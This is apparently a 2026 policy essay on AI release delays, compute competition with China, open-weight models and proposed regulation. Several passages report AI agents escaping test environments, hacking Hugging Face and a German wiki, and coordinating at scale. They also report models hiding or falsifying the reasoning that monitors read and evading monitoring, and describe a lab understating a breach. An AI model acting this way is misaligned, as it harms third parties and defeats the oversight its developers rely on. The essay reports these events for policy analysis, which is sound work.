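| Capacity of all data centres, 2026 | about 2.3 to 1 |
| AI compute, Parrack's estimate | about 9 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14 to 1 |
| Total compute that Nvidia and Huawei produce | about 25 to 1 |

The gap in AI compute is smaller than the gap in chip production partly because Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, over five times the power of Horinger. Their evidence includes a large mismatch in trade statistics, though they acknowledge that the customs category also covers ordinary servers.

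A lead in capability depends on more than these compute ratios. If copying a result took a ninth as much compute as finding it (an invented figure), a country with a ninth of the leader's compute could copy results as fast as the leader found them. When Anthropic urged tighter export controls in July, it said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Much of the American compute also serves customers, which earns money but does not directly improve the next model.

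Compute may still determine how a lead changes over several years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on chips, smuggling and rental.

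| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly | Gap in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated rental | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

The gap in 2030 would be the same whether controls are strict and China succeeds in chipmaking or controls are looser and China fails, so Washington controls only part of the outcome. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that strict controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. If they are right, the 17-to-1 result, which requires both strict controls and Chinese failure, is the least likely of the four.

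For now the United States is moving towards enforcement. On November 19 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting American compute in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group describes the argument linking such controls to pacing, which is that if rapid self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the United States can safely adopt one only if China slows down too. Export controls can slow China without its consent, but they don't affect the models it has already published.

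### Open weights set a floor

When leading labs hold back a model, the public can still use every open-weight model already published. A delay therefore withholds only what the labs' newest model can do beyond the best open-weight one. The best open-weight model got better in July 2026, when the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 and later that month let anyone download it. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that it ranked above most models from American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

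American businesses already rely on Chinese open-weight models. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider the use of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

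Following this advice would change who supplies the floor but would hardly lower it. On December 1, Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). That is about an eighth of the cost per completed task. The French company Mistral had released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

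A long delay would therefore require developers in at least three countries to cooperate, and some of them compete with the leaders by publishing model weights. Open-weight models lag the leading models by four to seven months in most measurements, so the leading labs could hold a capability back for roughly that long before one of these developers published something similar.

The floor is less secure than it looks, for two reasons. First, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, more than a dozen 80-gigabyte data-centre chips can hold, so most people who use one rent access from a company that runs it. A government can order companies on its territory to stop, but it can do little about hosts abroad or firms with their own machines. Second, the floor depends partly on the leading labs. If Chinese labs do learn as much from distillation as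 Anthropic says, they will learn more slowly when the leading labs release less, and the floor will rise more slowly too.

### Chips and power limit how many people can use a model

A lab can choose when to release a model and still be unable to serve everyone who wants it. In September, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, even though its Astra model was already on the market and the company presumably wanted the revenue. Siddiqui reported that existing subscribers kept their access and that the cheaper plans and the service for developers stayed open.

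Suppose a lab's machines can produce 100 trillion tokens a day. They can serve 100 million people who each use a million tokens a day asking questions, but only 10 million who each use ten million running agents. A shortage can therefore get worse as models become more useful, even if no machines break down.

OpenAI could decide when to stop selling subscriptions, but it needed more capacity from suppliers before it could start again. One or a few firms dominate the supply of the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such a market is losing an input altogether, because a higher price barely matters. If a mineral makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by 0.1%, while an embargo could stop production. One country produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Electricity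 is another constraint, because grids cannot connect new data centres as fast as companies want to build them.

Chinese developers also face a shortage of chips. Huawei has shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A Chinese lab that cannot serve foreign customers from its own data centres can publish its model's weights and let them run the model on hardware they obtain themselves. American export controls limit how many people Moonshot can serve directly, but American companies can run its published models on the best Nvidia chips available.

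### Washington's controls on releases

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the American government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the country now has a licensing system in practice.

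Jacob Helberg, an American official, said the curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). The curbs lasted 19 days, longer than either of OpenAI's voluntary training pauses that summer and autumn. Anthropic had already decided to release the models, so the delay was entirely the government's choice. OpenAI formally made the decision on GPT-5.6, but a company is unlikely to refuse a request from a government that can take its products off the market.

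Unlike a single lab, the US government can restrict several companies at once, so customers cannot simply switch to the nearest rival, but it cannot restrict a developer in Beijing. Kimi K3's weights were released less than four weeks after Anthropic's models became available again, so under a longer ban on American models, customers would soon have had a Chinese alternative.

It is hard to tell how often the government has influenced a release date since then. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). When a lab releases a model three weeks late, outsiders may not know whether the lab was being careful, had too few chips, or was waiting for an official to finish testing.

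### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
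2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. None of its four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly it may improve, sets a waiting period, or gives anyone outside the company a say in its release. The company should fix any fault an auditor finds, but the four layers don't require it to withhold the model until it does.

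Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Two weeks earlier, Karpf had complained about a race among "a handful of unencumbered tech companies", and the accord does little to address that complaint. Each company kept control of its own release dates, subject to any action the government might take under its June powers. Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers, whose open models set the minimum capability available to anyone, did not sign.

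The regular meetings may be the most useful part, since companies that want to agree on a pace of deployment need somewhere to discuss it. But a president's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, so their lawyers will probably keep release dates off the agenda.

### The European Union's powers over the market

Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days of revenue. A lab that expected a rival to gain several months on it might decide to pay the fine, but losing the European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

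If the Commission used that power, it would set the release date only for Europe. A lab could still release in America on schedule, and rivals could study the new capability from then on, so the race among the labs would continue at nearly the same speed. The global date would change only if a lab found it too costly or embarrassing to leave Europe out and delayed the release everywhere.

The law may be even weaker on what happens inside the labs. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such testing beyond the law's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*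 (2026). If they are right, the Commission has little power over how a model is trained, even though it can keep the finished model out of Europe.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's November essay asks for a federal law that would cover both releases and internal use. He does not trust voluntary action to be enough, because a single company that broke ranks could endanger everyone. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

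1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block releases, internal training and internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly employee-like access.
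4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. A company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Only the second and fifth principles would take much control of release dates away from the labs. The second would let officials stop a model before any customer has seen it, which the accord doesn't allow and the European law probably doesn't either. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for such decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secretive, perhaps partly because of Anthropic's experience in June.

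The waiting period is the most precise of the proposals. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), although Anthropic has so far adopted only 14. A company would still choose when to finish training, but the law would set the earliest date it could use the new model in its own research. It could sell the model to the public from the first day of the waiting period.

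Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period using a published model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each new AI system, but still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous system. If the delay grew in proportion to the 60-day result, a 90-day wait would add about six months. Amodei has said that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but a waiting period alone would add much less time than that.

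Amodei estimates the lead over China at 6 to 12 months, which is long enough for a delay of 126 days but not for one of two years. He would protect that lead with export controls, a ban on remote access to data centres, and better security against theft and distillation. If the takeoff model is roughly right, the part of his plan that the United States could carry out alone would gain about four months. To gain the rest of the two years, the United States would have to slow China down or persuade it to slow down too.

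Congress may be more willing to act after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Senate Democrats say AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects them to try to regulate it and Trump to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If Cohen is right and Congress lacks the votes to override, a law like Amodei's will have to wait until Trump leaves office in January 2029. If the time horizon METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow more than a hundredfold by then.

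## How concentration affects the public's ability to respond

The last premise is that the public benefits from a delay. A delay helps if people outside the labs use the time to learn what is coming and can act on it. A software company might fix its products, an agency might hire testers, or a legislature might pass a law. When only a few labs are at the frontier, outsiders have fewer companies to deal with but also fewer ways to find out what those companies have built.

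### From a finished model to everyday use

In 2026 OpenAI's models became able to break into computer systems without a person guiding each step. The table shows how that ability passed from the lab to its users.

| Stage | What happened | Who knew | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and internal use | Unreleased models attacked Hugging Face in July | The victim, then OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, managers and board |
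| Announcement | OpenAI disclosed in August that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level | Anyone who read the news | Officials and the public, mostly without access to the model |
| Limited access | A few testers got Astra's most advanced hacking abilities in September | The testers and OpenAI | The testers, within their terms of access |
| General release | Everyone else got the rest of Astra on September 3 | Any customer | Customers, independent researchers, courts and regulators |
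| Adoption | Organisations build the model into their work | Their staff, and some of the people affected | The same groups, plus employees and anyone harmed |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first outsider to learn of the ability. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI had a chance to object to the test before it caused damage.

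Outsiders had more warning of Astra. By August 10, Axios was reporting a partial pause over cyber concerns. Customers got the model 24 days later, on September 3, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Officials and journalists could ask questions in that time, but most had no way to test the answers.

Most ways of objecting to a model become available only at its release, when customers can cancel, courts can hear claims about a faulty product, and European officials can restrict sales. By then the lab may already have a more powerful model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on September 8, five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

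### How internal use widens the gap in knowledge

A lab that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Staff used it "heavily", along with another model called Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release as part of its research. People who read the company's report learned that Model 2 existed but could not try it.

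If labs hold every model for h months before release and keep developing new ones at the usual rate, the public's picture of the frontier is h months out of date. If time horizons inside the labs double every 3.6 months, as METR found for the frontier in general, the labs' best models have a time horizon 2^(h/3.6) times as long as the public's. That is about 1.5 times as long with a two-month delay and 3.2 times with a six-month delay. In the six-month case, the public would be judging AI by models that can do 27-hour tasks while the labs were using models that can do 86-hour ones.

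The gap between the labs and the public grows even faster if the internal models speed up research. A pause in training has the opposite effect, because the labs have nothing new to get used to while the public waits. Customers may see the same six-month delay in both cases, but the public can end up much further behind if the labs kept training.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

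The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. But neither company disputed the general picture in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. Anthropic's point seems right, given that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

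Mills reports the idea that companies could permanently keep the most capable models in-house and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science or mathematics. A hospital, for example, might get a diagnostic tool without access to the model behind it. This would make some kinds of misuse harder, but it would also make the gap in knowledge permanent and let a few companies choose which fields benefit first.

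Outsiders hear about unreleased models, but tend to hear about successes sooner than failures. Companies are glad to announce successes such as an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In a September letter to Congress, however, 26 attorneys general complained that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after news reports about it. They also accused the company of describing the Hugging Face breach as the work of a few agents pursuing a narrow goal, before outside researchers found that more than 1,200 had been collaborating as early as May. Anthropic's August report is a partial exception, because in it the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

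Even if the labs disclosed everything they knew, the public would have an incomplete picture, because the labs do not fully understand their own models. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide the written reasoning that monitors rely on, or write a misleading version of it. Axios reported that Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring.

A lab can close the gap without releasing a dangerous model by publishing test results, letting outsiders examine the model under supervision, and reporting accidents. From January 1, New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But a lab can report only what it has noticed, and in July the victim of an attack by OpenAI's agents noticed it before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

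### Adoption has its own speed

A released model affects most people only after someone puts it to work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this step in software development, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately. The same comparison for two coding tools that don't use AI showed very small effects.

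The study covers three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The increase rose to 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the programmer, and to 180% with agents that work alone. The effect was much smaller at later stages of the work.

| What the study counted | Level after adopting all three generations (before = 1) |
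|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Published versions of the software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human work that AI had not sped up, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what that implies, suppose finished software depends equally on code and review, and AI multiplies the code by A while review stays the same. Finished output is then multiplied by

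(0.5A⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code raises finished output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, so a better coding model can add little more until review also gets faster.

Use of the software grew even less than its supply. On four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of them. The study cannot show whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

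It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may be where agents help most. The 30% figure covers only developers who published versions before they adopted the tools. The developers in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. Demirer says in an article from MIT Sloan, his business school, that AI can also remove the later bottlenecks if the work does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

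Business spending on deploying AI grew more than fivefold in the year to September 2026, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. But a company can pay for an agent months before changing how anyone works. Researchers interviewed people at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, and MIT Sloan reports that these firms were at every stage, from first experiments to wide use. Altman said in May that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Meta and other companies had just announced large layoffs, but a former Microsoft executive told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any cut.

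Slow adoption gives the public time to respond even if no lab waits. If a new model takes two years to change how law firms hire, a six-week delay in its release makes little difference to a young lawyer. But slow adoption doesn't protect the public from an ability that needs only one user to cause harm, such as hacking a bank, or from a model that escapes before it has any customers.

### Institutions that move at a different speed

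In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He worries that the first serious policies are at least a year behind.

The evidence on software is a reason to doubt this for the economy as a whole, where effects have lagged well behind capabilities. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's main example, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities were a threat as soon as one person could misuse them. A legislature may have years to respond to changes in employment but only weeks to respond to a new way of attacking power stations.

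Besides speed, another difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites. People cannot predict a technology's effects well until it is too late to manage them easily. He says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought detailed safety laws would probably miss the worst risks, so it supported laws requiring labs to disclose their tests and accidents. On this view, a delay is most useful when the danger is clear enough to write a rule about but few people have the model yet. Limited access that includes outside testers may come closest to meeting both conditions.

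He has the opposite worry about medicine, where he expects AI to produce far more drug candidates than regulators can handle. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. If he is right, a six-month delay by the labs in releasing their models would do little for patients unless regulators used the time to prepare.

### A few firms are easier to watch

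Concentration reduces the number of staff a regulator needs, because there are fewer labs to oversee. METR placed six people at Anthropic. A government that wanted a team of that size in every frontier lab would need 30 people for five labs and 300 for fifty. It might be able to hire 30 people who understand frontier training, but probably not 300.

Large companies are also easier to hold responsible. They have known addresses, money to pay damages, and executives who want to stay on good terms with governments. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and halt certain risky cybersecurity tests. If hundreds of small developers had been running such tests, the attorneys general would have had to find those developers first.

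When there are fewer labs, the public is less likely to learn of a new capability early. Suppose each lab that reaches the capability has a 30% chance of revealing it within a month, independently of the others. The chance that the public hears about it from at least one lab is 97% with ten such labs and 66% with three. If the three have agreed to say nothing until they all release, the chance may be close to zero, apart from leaks. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has asked AI workers to report unsafe conduct through her office's whistleblower portal. Such reports matter more when there are few other sources.

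### When the regulated help write the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency ends up serving the industry it is meant to regulate. Concentration makes capture more likely, partly because a small group can organise more easily. If a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to an industry of four equal labs, each gains $250 million and has good reason to hire lobbyists. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, each gains only $1 million and would rather let others pay for the lobbying.

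Karpf describes a second route, through staff. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If outside evaluators earn a fifth as much as the lab employees working beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab. If they earn the same, he argues, the money will come from people deeply invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. The same problem would affect government inspectors, who usually earn even less, although a law can at least make them wait before joining a company they have inspected.

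A third route is through the content of the rules. Karpf says that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. If the required tests cost $50 million per model (an invented figure), they would take 0.3% of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, but half the yearly revenue of a lab with $100 million in sales. Anthropic's proposal applies only to models above a threshold of computing power, so it would exempt most small developers. The cost would fall hardest on labs about to reach the frontier, and might keep some of them out.

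The labs have put money and effort into shaping the law. Anthropic promised substantial funding for its proposals on model testing and lost jobs, and it helped pass disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards to replace differing state laws.

The leading labs do not always get what they want. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an effort to block state AI laws, after state officials from both parties campaigned against it (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025). The labs also disagree with one another, so lawmakers hear more than one side from people who understand the technology. Lawmakers could lose that advantage if labs that meet to agree on a pace of deployment also start to agree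 on what to tell Congress.

### Who should decide

Even sensible rules can be set by the wrong people. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everyone. He argued that if AI is the most consequential technology in history, its rules cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest in the matter because Cohere competes with those companies and might have to obey their rules, but everyone else in the industry with an opinion on it has an interest too.

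Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but doubts his commitment, and expects him to revise any proposal that hinders Anthropic. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf favours tougher use of existing powers over letting the industry design its own oversight. He cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to lead, could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

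The labs reply that they are asking for government oversight. Altman welcomed a federal framework for safety standards, and Amodei's proposals would let officials block AI models, including Anthropic's. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit that power to four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others.

This answers part of the objection, because a lab that officials can overrule is no longer regulating itself. It does not settle who chooses the four dangers or who decides what counts as a pass. Until such details are firm and public, outside audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled", in the words of Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution. The objection also applies to labs that don't wait, because releasing a powerful model as soon as possible is also a decision that a few unelected executives make for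 everyone else.

The September letter from the attorneys general is an attempt to put public officials in charge. The signatories represent 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, and they addressed it to the leaders of both parties in Congress. They want AI to develop at "an intentional pace", in the words of Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The labs may be able to prevent these harms on their own, the letter concedes, but their incentives make it unlikely that they will act quickly or effectively enough. The summary in Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists five demands:

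- federal oversight of safety tests and standards, led by experts
- government investigations of incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free from pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no federal override of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal ones

The fourth demand is close to what Amodei wants. The first two would have officials investigate for themselves instead of relying on what a lab chooses to disclose. The attorneys general have an interest too, since the fifth would protect their powers. They are already trying to hold labs accountable under existing state laws, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), but they told Congress that federal oversight was "urgently needed". Only Oklahoma's attorney general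 signed both this letter and the Republican one in August, so 40 attorneys general signed at least one.

### What the public has said and done

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, a finding the pollsters' own summary also stresses (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half gave that importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

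The Trump administration has almost the reverse priorities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". In the poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so voters who want AI to slow down have no obvious party to support.

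The poll also doesn't show that the public supports the labs' plans. Pollsters asked about the speed of development, and a trucker who fears losing their job may not care whether Anthropic releases its next model in January or March. People may also want AI to slow down without wanting the companies that build it to decide by how much.

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. On November 3 they sided against them in nearly every local measure on the ballot, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Amodei sees hostility to data centres largely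 as an outlet for wider economic worries about AI.

These votes alone seem unlikely to slow frontier AI much, because a developer that loses in one county can usually build in another. But they show that people can respond quickly when they know what a developer plans to build and can legally refuse it. The public has neither that knowledge nor that legal power when a model is unreleased. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, suggests using the same kind of power deliberately, by regulating how much electricity and water AI data centres can have.

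### Six months in which no agency changes

Suppose all the leading labs finish a dangerous new model on January 1 and agree to hold it until July 1. If no agency gets access to the model, hires testers or gains legal power during those six months, officials will be no better informed and no better able to respond on July 1 than they were on January 1.

The public would still avoid six months of the model's harms, though it would also miss six months of its benefits. The labs' safety researchers might fix a serious flaw, which would help everyone even if no agency acted. If the labs gave software companies limited access to the model, those companies could repair their products. These gains are real, and for hacking they may be most of what a delay can offer, but they all depend on what the labs choose to do with the time.

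Delaying a model's release could also leave the public less time to prepare. Suppose open-weight developers will match the model on July 1 whether or not the labs release it. If the labs release it in January, outsiders have six months to study it while its makers can still withdraw it. If the labs wait until July 1, their model arrives on the same day as an open-weight version that nobody can withdraw. However, if the open-weight developers depend on copying the released model, their version will also be late, and outsiders will still have six months to study the labs' version first. The labs may also use the model to build a stronger one during the delay, leaving officials further behind in July than they would have been in January.

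Now suppose a government team can test the model from January 1, with everything else unchanged. The team still cannot block the release, but by July it can tell hospitals and banks what to repair and tell Congress what to prohibit. If officials could block the release but not test the model, they would have to rely on the labs' own tests. Access therefore probably has to come before the power to block releases, and because only a few labs are at the frontier, a team of thirty could be enough to do the testing.

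Passing a new law takes longer. If it takes three years and work starts on the model's original release date, delaying the release by six months cuts the time the public spends with the model but without the law from 36 months to 30. If the law is already drafted and needs only five more months, the same delay lets it pass before the model is released.
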